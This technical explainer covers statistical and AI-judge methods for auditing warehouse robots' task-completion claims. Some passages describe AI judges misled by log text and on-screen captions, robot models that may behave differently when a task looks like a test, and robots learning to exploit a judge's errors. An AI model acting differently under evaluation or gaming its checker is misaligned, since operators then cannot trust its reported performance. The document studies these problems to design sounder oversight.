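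Warning the judges that the log might be wrong and telling them to judge from the frames removed most of the effect. GPT-6.1 Sol's flipped verdicts fell from 32 to 1. But the judges also made less use of accurate logs. On the intervals with lost progress, a correct log line raised Gemini's accuracy by 11.7 points over a neutral one without the warning, but lowered it by 1.7 points with the warning. For Qwen, the benefit fell from 18.6 to 12.5 points. This loss may not matter much in practice, since the log lines only restated the possible answers without adding detail about the task.

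Telling a model to ignore text doesn't always work as well. Xu (2026), in *Don't Read the Log*, showed judges computer-generated videos in which a requested action was visibly missing, such as a woman who picks up a mug but never drinks. Without a log, three open models accepted between 7% and 19% of these failures. With a log reporting success, they accepted 78% to 90%, and telling them to use only the frames reduced this to 41% to 63%. Several closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, barely changed their verdicts. But the closed GPT model in Zhao and Yang's experiment was the most easily swayed of the three they tested, so an operator can't assume from a model's maker or size that it will ignore a log.

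A judge that sees the log is a weaker check on it, even if it uses the log well, because its verdict is no longer independent of the robot's. The simplest rule is to withhold the log from any judge that decides whether a visible condition is met. The operator's software can still use the log's tote number and time to find the right pictures, as long as it doesn't pass the logged status to the judge.

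Some conditions concern how the robot did the task, such as whether it switched to manual control partway through. Xu recommends giving each question only the evidence that can answer it, so a separate check could look for a switch to manual control in the log. The judge's input should also exclude verdicts from other checks. When Xu added a small model's verdict to the log, the share of 36 videos of failed tasks that a larger model wrongly passed rose from 25% to 69%.

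Text in the camera's view can also mislead the model. In Xu's tests, captions claiming success raised one model's false-pass rate from 14% to 50%, and blurring the captions brought it back to 14%. A robot's status screen could plausibly have a similar effect, so the operator should cover it, crop it out or move the camera.

### RobAuditor: choosing and combining checks

Many tasks need more than one check. A camera may show that a needle is in a bottle cap but not whether the needle is damaged. *RobAuditor*, by Kenghagho, Weibel and colleagues (2025), describes a research system that selects checks to suit each action. Its test case is sterility testing in pharmaceutical laboratories, where robots must handle needles, flexible tubes and transparent containers.

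The robot sends RobAuditor a record of its actions and movements, along with its sensor data. RobAuditor stores this as a structured history and can replay it in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the workspace. The robot or a person can query whether an action succeeded, either during the task or later. RobAuditor then looks up the action, the objects and the available sensors, and runs every checking program whose stated scope covers them.

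To check whether a robot has grasped a bottle, one program might combine the robot's joint positions with a camera image. Another renders an image of the expected scene and compares it with the real one. Alt, Picklum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* that this comparison covers both the pixels and the meaning of the scene. Each program returns a yes or no, a confidence level, an explanation and possibly a plan for recovering from a failure.

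To judge a task with several steps, RobAuditor multiplies the probabilities that the individual steps succeeded and passes the task if the result is above 50%. Four steps that each passed with 80% confidence give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so the task fails. Multiplying is sensible if the errors in the four verdicts are unrelated, but if all four depend on the same camera, they may be right or wrong together, and the true probability could be as high as 80%.

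The confidences may be doubtful. Kenghagho and colleagues acknowledge that these values come from the system designers' judgement, and they had only sparse data from past runs to improve them. In their demonstration, a grasp failed because a person moved the canister unexpectedly. RobAuditor reported the failure and produced a recovery plan, which the robot carried out. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but the researchers did not measure how often RobAuditor's verdicts were wrong.

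RobAuditor also depends on the information the robot sends it. Its designers planned a mode that would infer the robot's actions from motion and sensor data alone, but had not yet built it. A warehouse that copied the design would need to add its own cameras and scales. Otherwise, several checks could agree only because they relied on the same faulty reading from the robot.

### The trade-off in "No Free Checker"

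*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods for checking robot behaviour and sorts them into four families by who or what supplies the judgement. It compares the families on availability and credibility. Availability covers how few resources a verdict takes, how early it arrives and how often someone can ask for one. Credibility is how much someone can learn about the task itself from a high score. The warehouse examples below are illustrations.

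| Family | Warehouse example | Availability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | An inspector opens the tote | Low, because people are slow and expensive | Closest to the purpose of the task, though people can be inconsistent |
| Rule-based and formal | Software passes any tote within a weight limit | High once the measurements exist | Strong if the rule and the measurements represent the task |
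| Learned and pretrained | An AI judge looks at a photograph | High | Depends on how the model performs outside its training and test data |
| Model-intrinsic | The robot's own model reports how certain it is of its grasp | Highest, because the robot computes it anyway | Indirect, because it describes the model and not the tote |

Wan and colleagues conclude that checks tend to be less credible the more available they are. They found this broad pattern by sorting the literature rather than by measuring it, and it has exceptions. A conveyor scale, for example, is fast and cheap but can be very reliable for a heavy item. The pattern still supports using a small number of human verdicts to test a cheaper check that covers every task.

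A judge is usually tested by how often it agrees with people, but that figure can mislead. If a judge agrees with people on 90 of 100 clips, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%. If 90 of those clips were successes, a judge that passed every clip would get the same score. The people may also be wrong, and the rate may not apply to other kinds of recordings. Wan and colleagues cite one judge whose accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real and computer-generated video of the same tasks.

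They recommend reporting nine measures:

1. The number of independent attempts behind each success rate.
2. False passes and false rejections separately, with the number of labels behind each.
3. Whether the attempts came from a person driving the robot, a script or the software under test.
4. Agreement with human labels, and between two human labellers.
5. The gap between the judge's scores and the actual success rates.
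6. The change in error on a type of robot that the judge was not trained on.
7. How much of a robot's improvement in training is confirmed by judges it did not train against.
8. How the judge's error changes as the robot trains.
9. The false passes that a deliberate search can find.

The last three matter if a robot learns from the judge's scores, because it could then learn to exploit the judge's errors. If a vendor uses the operator's judge to improve its robots, the operator should keep a second judge whose scores the vendor never sees.

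### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

An operator who knows the judge's false-pass and false-rejection rates can correct its overall pass rate. Let *s* be the true success rate, *p* the share of all tasks that the judge passes, *a* the share of successes it passes, and *b* the share of failures it passes.

1. Correct passes make up *a* × *s* of all tasks, and false passes make up *b* × (1 − *s*).
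2. Adding them gives *p* = *a* × *s* + *b* × (1 − *s*).
3. Solving for the true success rate gives *s* = (*p* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*).

Suppose a judge passes 99% of successes, 30% of failures, and 90% of all tasks. The true success rate is then (0.90 − 0.30) ÷ (0.99 − 0.30), or about 87%. In 1,000 tasks, about 870 succeed, and the judge passes 861 of them. It also passes 39 of the 130 failures, for a total of 900.

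The accuracy of the corrected success rate depends on the estimates of *a* and *b*. If the 30% comes from 40 labelled failures, of which the judge passed 12, the real share could plausibly be from 18% to 45%, which would put the true success rate between about 89% and 83%. If *a* is 97% instead of 99%, the corrected rate rises from 87% to almost 90%. Errors in the human labels affect both estimates.

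Small errors matter much more when *a* and *b* are close. If a judge passes 80% of successes and 60% of failures, a one-point error in the observed pass rate shifts the corrected rate by five points. If *a* and *b* are equal, the verdicts contain no information about success, and the formula divides by zero.

The formula can also give an impossible answer. With the 99% and 30% above, an observed pass rate of 99.5% would imply a true success rate of 100.7%. The cause could be chance in a small sample or a change in the judge's error rates.

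The judge's error rates can change without an obvious sign. Suppose the vendor fixes the failures that are easy to see, and most of the remaining ones are hidden under packing paper. The judge might now pass 60% of failures instead of 30%. An observed pass rate of 90% would then mean a true success rate of about 77%, but an operator still using the old rates would calculate 87%. A new camera position, different products or an updated judge could also change the rates, so each requires new labels.

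Tasks where the judge answers "cannot tell" have to be counted separately. Suppose the judge decides 900 of 1,000 tasks and passes 810, and a person decides the 100 it couldn't and passes 70. Correcting the 810 gives about 783 successes, and adding the person's 70 gives about 853, or 85% of all tasks. This correction only works if the operator measures *a* and *b* solely on tasks the judge decided.

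The correction makes the total more accurate but doesn't identify which passed totes are wrong. In the example with 900 passes, 39 (about 4%) are failures, and finding them would take another kind of check.

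## Choosing how many tasks to check, and which

A person who opens totes and counts their contents may only manage a few hundred a week, so the operator has to choose which tasks to check this way. The number of checks needed depends on whether the operator wants to approve a new robot, estimate the true completion rate or find out whether false completion claims occur at all.

### How the decision sets the number

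To accept or reject a new robot, the operator needs a minimum success rate and a tolerable risk of accepting a robot that falls short of it. Suppose the minimum is 98% and the risk is 5%. If the test allows no failures, the robot must complete 149 trials in a row, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is about 5%. But a robot with a true success rate of 99%, which exceeds the minimum, would pass only 22% of the time. Allowing 5 failures in about 525 trials raises that robot's chance of passing to about 57% and keeps the operator's risk at 5%. ASTM's docking test requires at least 29 successes in a row, which supports a much weaker conclusion, because a vehicle that docks correctly 90% of the time would pass about 5% of the time.

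An estimate of the completion rate needs a margin of error. If about 3% of the robot's completion claims are false, 280 random checks give a margin of roughly two percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes about four times as many checks, or 1,120. The operator also has to sample tasks that the robot reported as failed, since some of them may have succeeded.

To find out whether false claims occur, the operator can ignore reported failures and check only claims. A single confirmed case settles the question.

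### Two rules for rare false claims

Suppose an operator checks 300 claims and finds none false. The false-claim rate could still be above zero, and a 95% upper bound shows how far above it could plausibly be:

1. If a share *p* of claims is false and the checks are independent, each check finds a true claim with probability 1 − *p*.
2. The chance that all 300 are true is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.
3. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 1 minus the 300th root of 0.05, or 0.99%.

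If a random sample of 300 claims contains no false ones, the 95% upper bound on the false-claim rate is about 1%, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Among 9,900 claims, almost 100 could still be false. Dividing 3 by the number of checks approximates the upper bound. With only ten clean checks, the bound is 26%, which is too high to be much use.

The same reasoning gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. If 0.5% of claims are false, the chance that *n* checks find none of them is 0.995ⁿ. This is 5% or less when *n* is at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995, which is 597.6, so the operator needs 598 checks. With 300 checks, the operator would find no false claims 22% of the time.

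Both rules assume a large number of claims and a check that makes no mistakes. In a batch of 1,000 claims with 5 false ones, 450 checks are enough because they cover a large share of the batch. If the check misses a fifth of false claims, the 598 checks needed for a large batch rise to 748.

### Drawing the sample after the robot has finished

These calculations also require the tasks to be selected at random. An inspector who checks the nearest totes, or the first ones of each shift, may never check any from the aisle where the robot has trouble.

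For example, the operator's software could finalize a list of finished tasks every half hour and give each task the same chance of selection. The list should come from the warehouse management system, because a task missing from the robot's log could otherwise never be selected. An inspector would then check the selected totes before anyone moves them. If that is impractical, the operator can photograph and weigh every tote and examine only the selected records later, provided that those records show whether the end-state condition was met.

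Tasks should be selected for checking only after they are finished, so that nobody can treat them differently. A vendor that knew the list in advance could assign a remote driver to watch those tasks, run the robot more slowly or skip the difficult ones. Even if the vendor only wanted to avoid an embarrassing breakdown during an inspection, the sample would look better than ordinary work. A robot controlled by a learned model might also behave differently if its instructions or surroundings marked a task as a test. The selection software should therefore have no connection to the robot or the vendor's systems.

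It helps if the inspector doesn't know which robot did the task or what it reported. Wan and colleagues cite a research precedent, RoboArena, in which people compare two robot policies without knowing which is which.

Some selected totes will have left the building before anyone can check them. Replacing them with totes that are easier to find would bias the sample if the missing ones differ from the rest. Suppose an operator selects 400 claims, finds 12 false and cannot check 20. The share of false claims would be 3% if all 20 were true and 8% if all 20 were false. Most operators would find that range too wide, so it is worth trying hard to reach every selected tote.

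Complaints and alarms are also good reasons to check a task, and these checks may find more false claims per hour than random ones. The operator should keep their results separate from the random sample, because including them would exaggerate the false-claim rate.

### Separate samples for item types, shifts and software versions

A simple random sample may contain very few of the tasks that worry the operator. Suppose 900 of 9,900 claims come from robots with new software. A random sample of 400 would include about 36 of those claims, and even if all 36 were true, the upper bound on the new version's false-claim rate would be about 8%.

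Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the tasks into groups and drawing a random sample from each. If the operator checks 200 claims from each version, it might find 10 false ones with the new software (5%) and 4 with the old (2%). Pooling them would give 14 in 400, or 3.5%, which is too high because the new version is overrepresented. Each rate has to count in proportion to its share of the work:

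(9,000 × 2% + 900 × 5%) ÷ 9,900 = 2.3%

The operator has to limit how many groups it checks separately. Five item types, three shifts and two software versions make 30 combinations, so 300 checks in each would total 9,000. A practical compromise is to guarantee enough checks for each group in the one division most likely to matter, which after an update is usually software version, and to spread the rest across item types and shifts in proportion to the number of tasks in each.

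### An audit of 10,000 tasks

In this invented example, a warehouse assigns 10,000 tasks in a month. The robots report 9,900 completions and 100 failures, so the vendor's dashboard shows a 99% completion rate. The operator checks 400 randomly selected completion reports and finds 12 false.

Of the 400 claims in the sample, 12 (3%) were false. At that rate, 297 of all 9,900 claims would be false and 9,603 would be real completions. If all 100 reported failures were real, the true completion rate would be about 96%.

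The sample of 400 contained only 12 false claims, and another sample of the same size might have contained 8 or 17. Wilson's interval accounts for this variation and handles small counts better than a simple plus-or-minus margin. Here *p* is the sample's false-claim rate, 0.03, *n* is the sample size, 400, and *z* is 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence.

1. The centre is (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), which is 3.45%.
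2. The half-width is *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), which is 1.72 percentage points.
3. The false share could therefore plausibly be from 1.7% to 5.2%, or about 170 to 510 claims.
4. The true completion rate is then between 93.9% and 97.3%.

The vendor's 99% lies outside this range, so chance in the selection is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

The assumption that reported failures are real is easy to test. A robot may report a failure because of a sensor fault even though the item is in its bin, or because it finished just after a time limit expired. The operator could check all 100 reported failures, as long as the inspector arrives before a worker corrects the task. If 30 turned out to be complete, the estimate would rise from 96.0% to 96.3%. If the operator instead checked a random 30 and all were real failures, the first rule would put the upper bound on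 the share of reported failures that were actually complete near 10%. That is about 10 tasks, which could add only 0.1 points to the estimate.

Even if all 100 had succeeded, the completion rate would be only 97%. The assumption matters much more for a robot that often reports failure. If a robot reported 1,000 failures in 10,000 tasks and 30% of those reports were wrong, the completion rate would shift by three points.

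### When failures come in groups

The interval above is based on the 400 checks being independent. Suppose the inspector instead chose 20 pallets at random and checked all 20 totes on each. If a robot had misread its position while loading one pallet, several totes on that pallet could be wrong for the same reason, so the second wrong tote would add less information than the first.

Statisticians measure this with a correlation within groups. It is 0 if tasks in a group are no more alike than tasks from different groups, and 1 if each group succeeds or fails as a whole. For groups of *m* tasks with correlation *r*, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

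1 + (*m* − 1) × *r* = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

With a correlation of 0.1, the 400 checks give only as much information as about 138 independent ones (400 ÷ 2.9). The range for the true completion rate widens to roughly 92% to 98%. The upper bound for a clean sample of 300 likewise rises from 1% to about 2.9%.

Spreading the same number of checks over more pallets recovers most of the loss. Checking four totes from each of 100 pallets would be equivalent to about 308 independent checks, and checking two from each of 200 would be equivalent to about 364. The inspector has to walk further, so the best number of totes per pallet depends on how long it takes to reach each pallet.

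An operator can estimate the correlation from its own past checks by seeing whether false claims cluster in a few pallets, robots or hours more than they would by chance. The relevant groups may not be obvious. For example, one misplaced rack marker could cause errors on many pallets, all from the same aisle.

Robot benchmarks also contain groups of related runs. *PROVE* (2026) used 6,500 simulated runs to test one robot policy on 65 actions, with 10 scenes per action and 10 runs per scene. People labelled 3,762 of the runs as successes. Repeated runs in the same scene are partly redundant for predicting performance in new scenes. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between runs in the same scene, the 6,500 runs would be about as informative as 3,400 independent runs.

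### Fixed samples, acceptance sampling and sequential tests

The 400-claim audit used a fixed sample. The operator chose the number beforehand, completed all the checks, and then calculated the result once. Two other types of method suit different decisions.

#### ISO 2859-1 and audits of a declared rate

Acceptance sampling means inspecting part of a batch of goods, called a lot, to decide whether to release the whole lot. The best-known international scheme is ISO 2859-1, now in its third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026). Vandenbemden traces the scheme to a US military standard, MIL-STD-105, in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026). He adds that a "supplier" can also be an internal one that passes products from one process to the next, which fits a robot handing totes to a packing station.

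The parties agree on an acceptance quality limit (AQL), then look up how many items to inspect and how many defective ones to allow. ISO describes the AQL as the worst tolerable average over a continuing series of lots, so an individual lot that passes may be considerably worse than the AQL. *ISO 2859-1:2026*, an introduction from the US standards institute ANSI, is therefore misleading when it explains an AQL of 1% as allowing at most one defective item per 100 in a lot.

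Suppose a day's stows form a lot, and the plan is to check 80 and accept the lot if no more than 2 are wrong. A lot with 3% wrong stows would pass 57% of the time, but the chance of five such lots in a row passing is about 6%. The scheme relies on inspecting successive lots in this way. Its switching rules tighten inspection when quality deteriorates, and can stop it altogether, but they allow smaller samples when quality is consistently good. The new edition also lets a qualified producer move to skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors skip some lots at random.

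ISO intends the scheme to cover one producer and one production process at a time. A software update that changes how a robot grasps could reasonably count as a new process. If so, the operator should restart normal inspection after the update instead of relying on the old version's good record.

A different part of the series, ISO 2859-4, applies when a vendor states that at most 1% of its claims are false. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2002), an earlier edition of that part, advises against using Parts 1 to 3 to verify a declared quality level in an audit, because those parts balance the risks for decisions about releasing goods. For a declared level of 1%, its standard plan is to check 80 items and contradict the declaration if more than 2 are bad. There is a 4.7% risk that this plan contradicts a correct declaration. If the vendor's real rate is 6.5%, there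 is a 10% chance that the plan fails to contradict the declaration.

The plan therefore often misses moderate exaggeration. If 3% of claims were false, as in the 10,000-task example, it would contradict the vendor's 1% only 43% of the time. ISO accordingly advises describing a favourable result as a lack of strong evidence against the declared level, not as confirmation of it. It also rules out the procedure when the declared level is itself an estimate from a sample of the same items. ISO's *Règles d'échantillonnage pour les contrôles par attributs* (2020), the French text of the current edition, keeps 5% and 10% as the limits for the two risks, with slightly different sample sizes. It permits stratified samples only if each group is sampled in proportion to its size, so its plans do not allow deliberate oversampling of new software.

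#### Stopping early

A sequential test lets the operator review results as they arrive and stop checking once the results are clear enough. Stopping this way with a calculation meant for a fixed sample causes errors.

Suppose a contract requires an observed success rate of 99%, and the vendor may end the test at any point after 100 tasks. A robot with a true success rate of 98% has about a 1% chance of passing a fixed test of 1,000 tasks. If the vendor can stop as soon as the running rate reaches 99%, that chance rises to nearly 50%. Much of the increase comes from the first 100 tasks, when luck affects the rate most, and the rest comes from later chances to stop.

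*AnyRank* (2026) notes that stopping a test at will increases the rate of false positives unless the test corrects for it. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that extending an inconclusive test causes the same problem. If 50 trials don't show a difference, a researcher who adds 20 more and reruns a fixed-sample test on all 70 no longer has the original error rate.

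The STEP method compares two robot policies. The evaluator sets the permitted error rate and the maximum number of trials at the start. After each pair of trials, the evaluator uses a rule to decide whether to choose one policy, choose the other or continue. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

N-SCORE, a later method introduced in *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), can also use partial credit. It gives each trial a score from 0 to 1 and tracks a value that works like a gambler's stake, starting at 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies the stake by 1 + *k* × (new policy's score − old policy's score), where *k* lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the stake can't grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An evaluator who stops at 20 and concludes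 that the new policy is better therefore has a false-positive risk of at most 5%, however often they check the results.

N-SCORE reduced testing by up to 70% compared with fixed batches. This saving comes from comparisons of robot policies in laboratories and simulators, where 10 to 60 trials are typical, so it doesn't predict the saving in a warehouse audit.

For a single success rate, IEC's *Reliability testing* (2019), the standard IEC 61123, provides ready-made sequential plans with a maximum number of trials, as well as fixed ones. The underlying method is simple enough to show with an invented example. An operator wants to distinguish a false-claim rate of 1% from one of 3%, with a risk of about 5% of either mistake:

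1. It starts with a ratio of 1.
2. Each false claim multiplies the ratio by 3 (0.03 ÷ 0.01), and each true claim multiplies it by about 0.98 (0.97 ÷ 0.99).
3. If the ratio reaches 19, the operator stops and concludes that the rate is nearer 3%. If it falls to 1/19, the operator concludes that the rate is nearer 1%.

The test would end in the vendor's favour after a run of 145 true claims, or against the vendor if three of the first 20 claims were false. On average, it would take roughly 200 to 300 checks, compared with about 520 for a fixed sample with the same risks.

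IEC's plans and this example both assume independent trials with a constant chance of success. Three wrong totes from one badly loaded pallet would not be independent failures, but they could end the test before the inspector had seen a second pallet. The inspector should therefore spread the checks across the site.

| Method | Best suited to | What the parties settle first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
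| Fixed sample | Estimating a rate | The number of checks | Takes every check even if the answer is obvious early |
| ISO 2859-1 | Releasing a continuing series of lots | The lots, the AQL and the inspection plan | Weak protection against a single bad lot |
| ISO 2859-4 | Testing a vendor's declared rate | The declared rate and the plan | Often misses a moderate exaggeration |
| Sequential test | Accepting a robot or comparing two versions | The permitted errors and the stopping rule | The observed rate at the stopping point is a biased estimate |

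### Adding a cheap check on every task

An operator with an AI judge on every tote can combine the judge's results with the 400 careful checks by using prediction-powered inference. This method takes the judge's results on the remaining tasks and corrects them with its average error on the checked sample. It does not need separate estimates of the judge's false-pass and false-rejection rates, as a correction based on those rates would.

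*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a formula for this. Applied to false claims, it becomes:

estimate = *w* × (share the judge flags among unsampled claims) + (false share in the sample − *w* × share the judge flags in the sample)

The weight *w* determines how much the judge's results count. If the operator fixes *w* beforehand and the sample is random, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased.

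To continue the invented audit, suppose the judge flags 9 of the 12 false claims in the sample and 11 of the 388 true ones, for a total of 20, or 5.0%. It flags 418 of the other 9,500 claims, or 4.4%. By chance, the random sample has a slightly higher share of flagged claims than the rest, which suggests that its 3% false-claim rate is a little too high as an estimate for all the claims.

| Weight *w* | Estimated false-claim rate | Independent checks that would give the same precision |
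|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the judge) | 3.0% | 400 |
| 0.42 | 2.7% | about 576 |
| 1 (use the judge in full) | 2.4% | about 318 |

A weight near 0.42 gives the best precision with these numbers. At full weight, the estimate is less precise than it would be without the judge, because the judge's false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. The last column is the effective sample size, which *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends as a measure of how much human checking a judge saves.

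The operator usually has to estimate the best weight, and here the estimate would depend heavily on 12 false claims. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that even a well-chosen weight can do harm in small samples, although earlier theory suggested that it never could in very large ones. The combined estimate is better than the careful checks alone only if the cheap and careful results correlate strongly enough for the sample size. One safeguard is to set the weight from the previous month's data. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the sample size, which reduce to the ordinary ones if the cheap check is uninformative.

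Inspectors must still carefully check some claims that the judge passed, but they can open a larger share of the flagged totes if the calculation then weights each group correctly, as with software versions. Choosing each new tote based on earlier results is harder to correct for. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume that selection doesn't depend on earlier results, although some newer versions relax this assumption.

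Wan and colleagues describe SureSim, which uses the same idea to combine simulated and real robot tests. It pairs a small number of real trials with simulated ones and shifts the simulated success rate by the average difference between each pair. They argue that this correction would need recalculating if the robot's policy were trained further. A warehouse operator should likewise draw a new sample of careful checks after each software update.

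## Comparing a robot with its own past behaviour

Random checks can show how many of a month's completion claims were false, but a fault that begins early in the month may not stand out until the operator adds up the results. Robots produce other data with every task, such as how long it took, and a change in those data can prompt the operator to look sooner. To recognise a change, the operator needs a baseline, which is a statistical description of how a particular robot behaved during a period accepted as normal.

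Even a flawed measurement can help show whether a robot's behaviour has changed. If a robot's scale always reads 200 g too high, the error cancels out when the operator compares this week's readings with last month's. But the comparison can't show whether the robot was right to begin with.

### Building the baseline

Suppose a warehouse has 20 robots that each do 100 tasks a day. (All the warehouse figures in this section are invented.) The operator could proceed like this:

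1. Choose a few signals that are likely to change when the work goes wrong.
2. Choose a reference period of about two weeks, and check a random sample of its tasks against the end-state condition. Thirty checks per robot without a false claim put the upper bound on that robot's false-claim rate near 10%. This rules out a robot that is usually wrong, but not one with 3% false claims.
3. Group the tasks by type and load, and calculate a mean and a standard deviation for each group.
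4. Set limits for each signal, after deciding how many false alarms the staff can handle.
5. When a signal crosses its limit, check the robot's latest results physically, then look for the cause.
6. Replace the baseline only for reasons that a written rule allows.

| Signal | What a change might mean | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | More retries, remote driving or detours | The robot, or the operator from barcode scans at both ends |
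| Motor current | Friction, wear or a heavier load | The robot |
| Path error (distance between the commanded and measured paths) | Slipping wheels or a loose joint | The robot, or an external tracking system |
| Retry rate | Worn suction cups or new packaging | The robot |
| Independently measured defects | Wrong results, whatever the cause | The operator |

Grouping prevents a change in the work from looking like a change in the robot. If a robot takes 38 seconds with a light tote and 50 with a heavy one, and heavy totes go from 20% to 40% of its work, its average time rises from 40.4 to 42.8 seconds with nothing wrong. The operator can still put all the groups on one chart by converting each reading *x* into a standard score:

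*y* = (*x* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that task's group in the reference period. A score of 2 means two standard deviations above the group's mean, whatever the load.

### The control chart

A control chart plots readings in order and triggers an alarm when one is more than three standard deviations from the mean. For a task that takes 40 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, the limits are 28 and 52 seconds.

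If the readings follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them fall outside the limits by chance, which is one false alarm per 370 tasks on average. The 20 robots do 2,000 tasks a day, so checking one signal per task would produce about five false alarms a day, and checking five signals would produce about 27.

The chart is slow to detect small changes. If a worn gripper adds 4 seconds to each task, the upper limit is still two standard deviations above the new mean, so only about 2.3% of tasks exceed it. The first alarm comes after 44 tasks on average (1 ÷ 0.0228). One such change in ten would go undetected for 100 tasks, or a full day's work.

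These averages assume that the operator knows the true mean and standard deviation, which is unlikely in practice according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from a maker of statistics software. An estimate of the standard deviation from 50 tasks can easily be 10% too low. The limits would then be at 2.7 true standard deviations, and the site would have about 14 false alarms a day on one signal instead of five. Cycle times also tend to have a long upper tail because a few tasks need several retries, and this adds false alarms. Charting the retries separately would help reduce them.

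Counts need a different formula. If *p* is the normal share of false claims and *n* the number of checks, the limits are:

*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With 400 checks a month and a normal defect rate of 3%, the upper limit is 5.6%. If the true rate rose to 5%, the chance of an alarm in any one month would be only a little over a quarter. Defects are the most relevant signal, but there are usually too few careful checks to reveal a change quickly, so the operator also needs signals that cover every task.

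### The cumulative-sum chart

The control chart judges each reading alone. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations, so it suits small shifts and, as JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* points out, gradual drift. It keeps two running sums, one for readings that are too high and one for readings that are too low. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the formulas:

C⁺ = max(0, previous C⁺ + *y* − *k*)

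C⁻ = max(0, previous C⁻ − *y* − *k*)

Both sums start at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when either exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from accumulating. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting *k* to half the shift that the user most wants to detect, because no other chart with the same false-alarm rate then detects that shift faster on average. For a shift of one standard deviation, *k* is 0.5. A common choice for *h* is 5.

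In this example, a robot that normally takes 40 seconds has begun to slow down:

| Task | Time (seconds) | *y* − *k* | C⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 43 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 47 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 44 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 42 | 0.00 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 48 | 1.50 | 4.25 |
| 7 | 46 | 1.00 | 5.25 |

The alarm comes at the seventh task, although none of the seven came near the control chart's limit of 52 seconds. The operator can use the last time the sum was at zero as a rough estimate of when the change began, and so decide how far back to check.

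With these settings, SigmaXL gives an average of 10.38 observations before a shift of one standard deviation causes an alarm, compared with 44 for the control chart. SAS's *XCHART Statement* quotes a 1976 paper in which Lucas also put the advantage at about fourfold.

The CUSUM gives false alarms almost as often, with one per 465 observations on average, or about four a day at 2,000 tasks. By a standard approximation, raising *h* from 5 to 8 reduces false alarms to about one per 9,500 tasks, or one every five days, and increases the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift only from about 10 tasks to 16. For a warehouse, the longer delay would usually be worth accepting to get fewer false alarms.

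Averaging readings also helps a plain control chart. SigmaXL notes that averages of four readings detect a shift of one standard deviation as well as single readings detect a shift of two. That works out at about 25 tasks to detect the smaller shift, with one false alarm per 1,480 tasks. An operator who finds the running sums hard to explain to staff may prefer this chart.

Operators can use an existing international standard instead of inventing their own rules. iTeh Standards' *Control charts* describes ISO 7870-4, which covers CUSUM charts for both measurements and counts.

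### NIST's tests for loss of accuracy

A robot arm can gradually lose accuracy while still completing every cycle. Qiao and Weiss (2016), in *Advancing Measurement Science to Assess Monitoring, Diagnostics, and Prognostics for Manufacturing Robotics*, call this kind of decline a soft failure. A hard failure stops production, so people notice it, but a robot with a soft failure may go on drilling or welding in the wrong place. The accuracy required depends on the job. Qiao and Weiss cite 5 mm for spot welding, 0.5 mm for arc welding and 0.1 mm for laser welding.

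The two NIST researchers designed a quick test that uses an external instrument:

1. A technician mounts a special target on the tool at the end of the arm, without removing the tool, and places two high-speed colour cameras nearby.
2. The robot runs through a fixed loop of positions that are near, far, high and low, so that the test covers the arm both folded and stretched out.
3. At two of the positions, the arm turns its joints while trying to keep the tip of the tool still. If the tip moves, one joint may have an offset.
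4. The cameras record the tool's position, its orientation and the time.
5. Software compares the results with the robot's specifications and with earlier runs.

The loop was expected to take about five minutes. Qiao and Weiss suggest running it before a production cycle, after a change in the workstation or its surroundings, and whenever someone suspects a decline. They would take a new baseline when the robot gets a new batch of programs. If a robot breaks down and its replacement matches the old robot's baseline, the replacement can run the old programs without new teaching or calibration.

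NIST tried the measurements on a UR5, a small industrial arm. NIST's *Degradation Measurement of Robot Arm Position Accuracy* gives the tool's distance from its nominal positions, along with joint readings taken 125 times a second. The arm stopped at randomly selected locations under different temperatures, loads and speeds. Qiao and Weiss (2018) explain that the external measurement detects a loss of accuracy and the controller's joint data help find the cause.

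The results so far suggest that the method is feasible. Qiao and Weiss (2019), in *Industrial Robot Accuracy Degradation Monitoring and Quick Health Assessment*, used simulations and experiments to test a model that separates the robot's errors from the measuring instrument's uncertainty. Without that separation, an error in the cameras could be mistaken for an error in the robot. According to NIST's *Making Maintenance Smarter* (2019), the assessment takes as little as 10 minutes, and NIST was looking for manufacturers willing to pilot it. These laboratory results don't show how often robots in factories lose accuracy, or how many bad parts the test would prevent.

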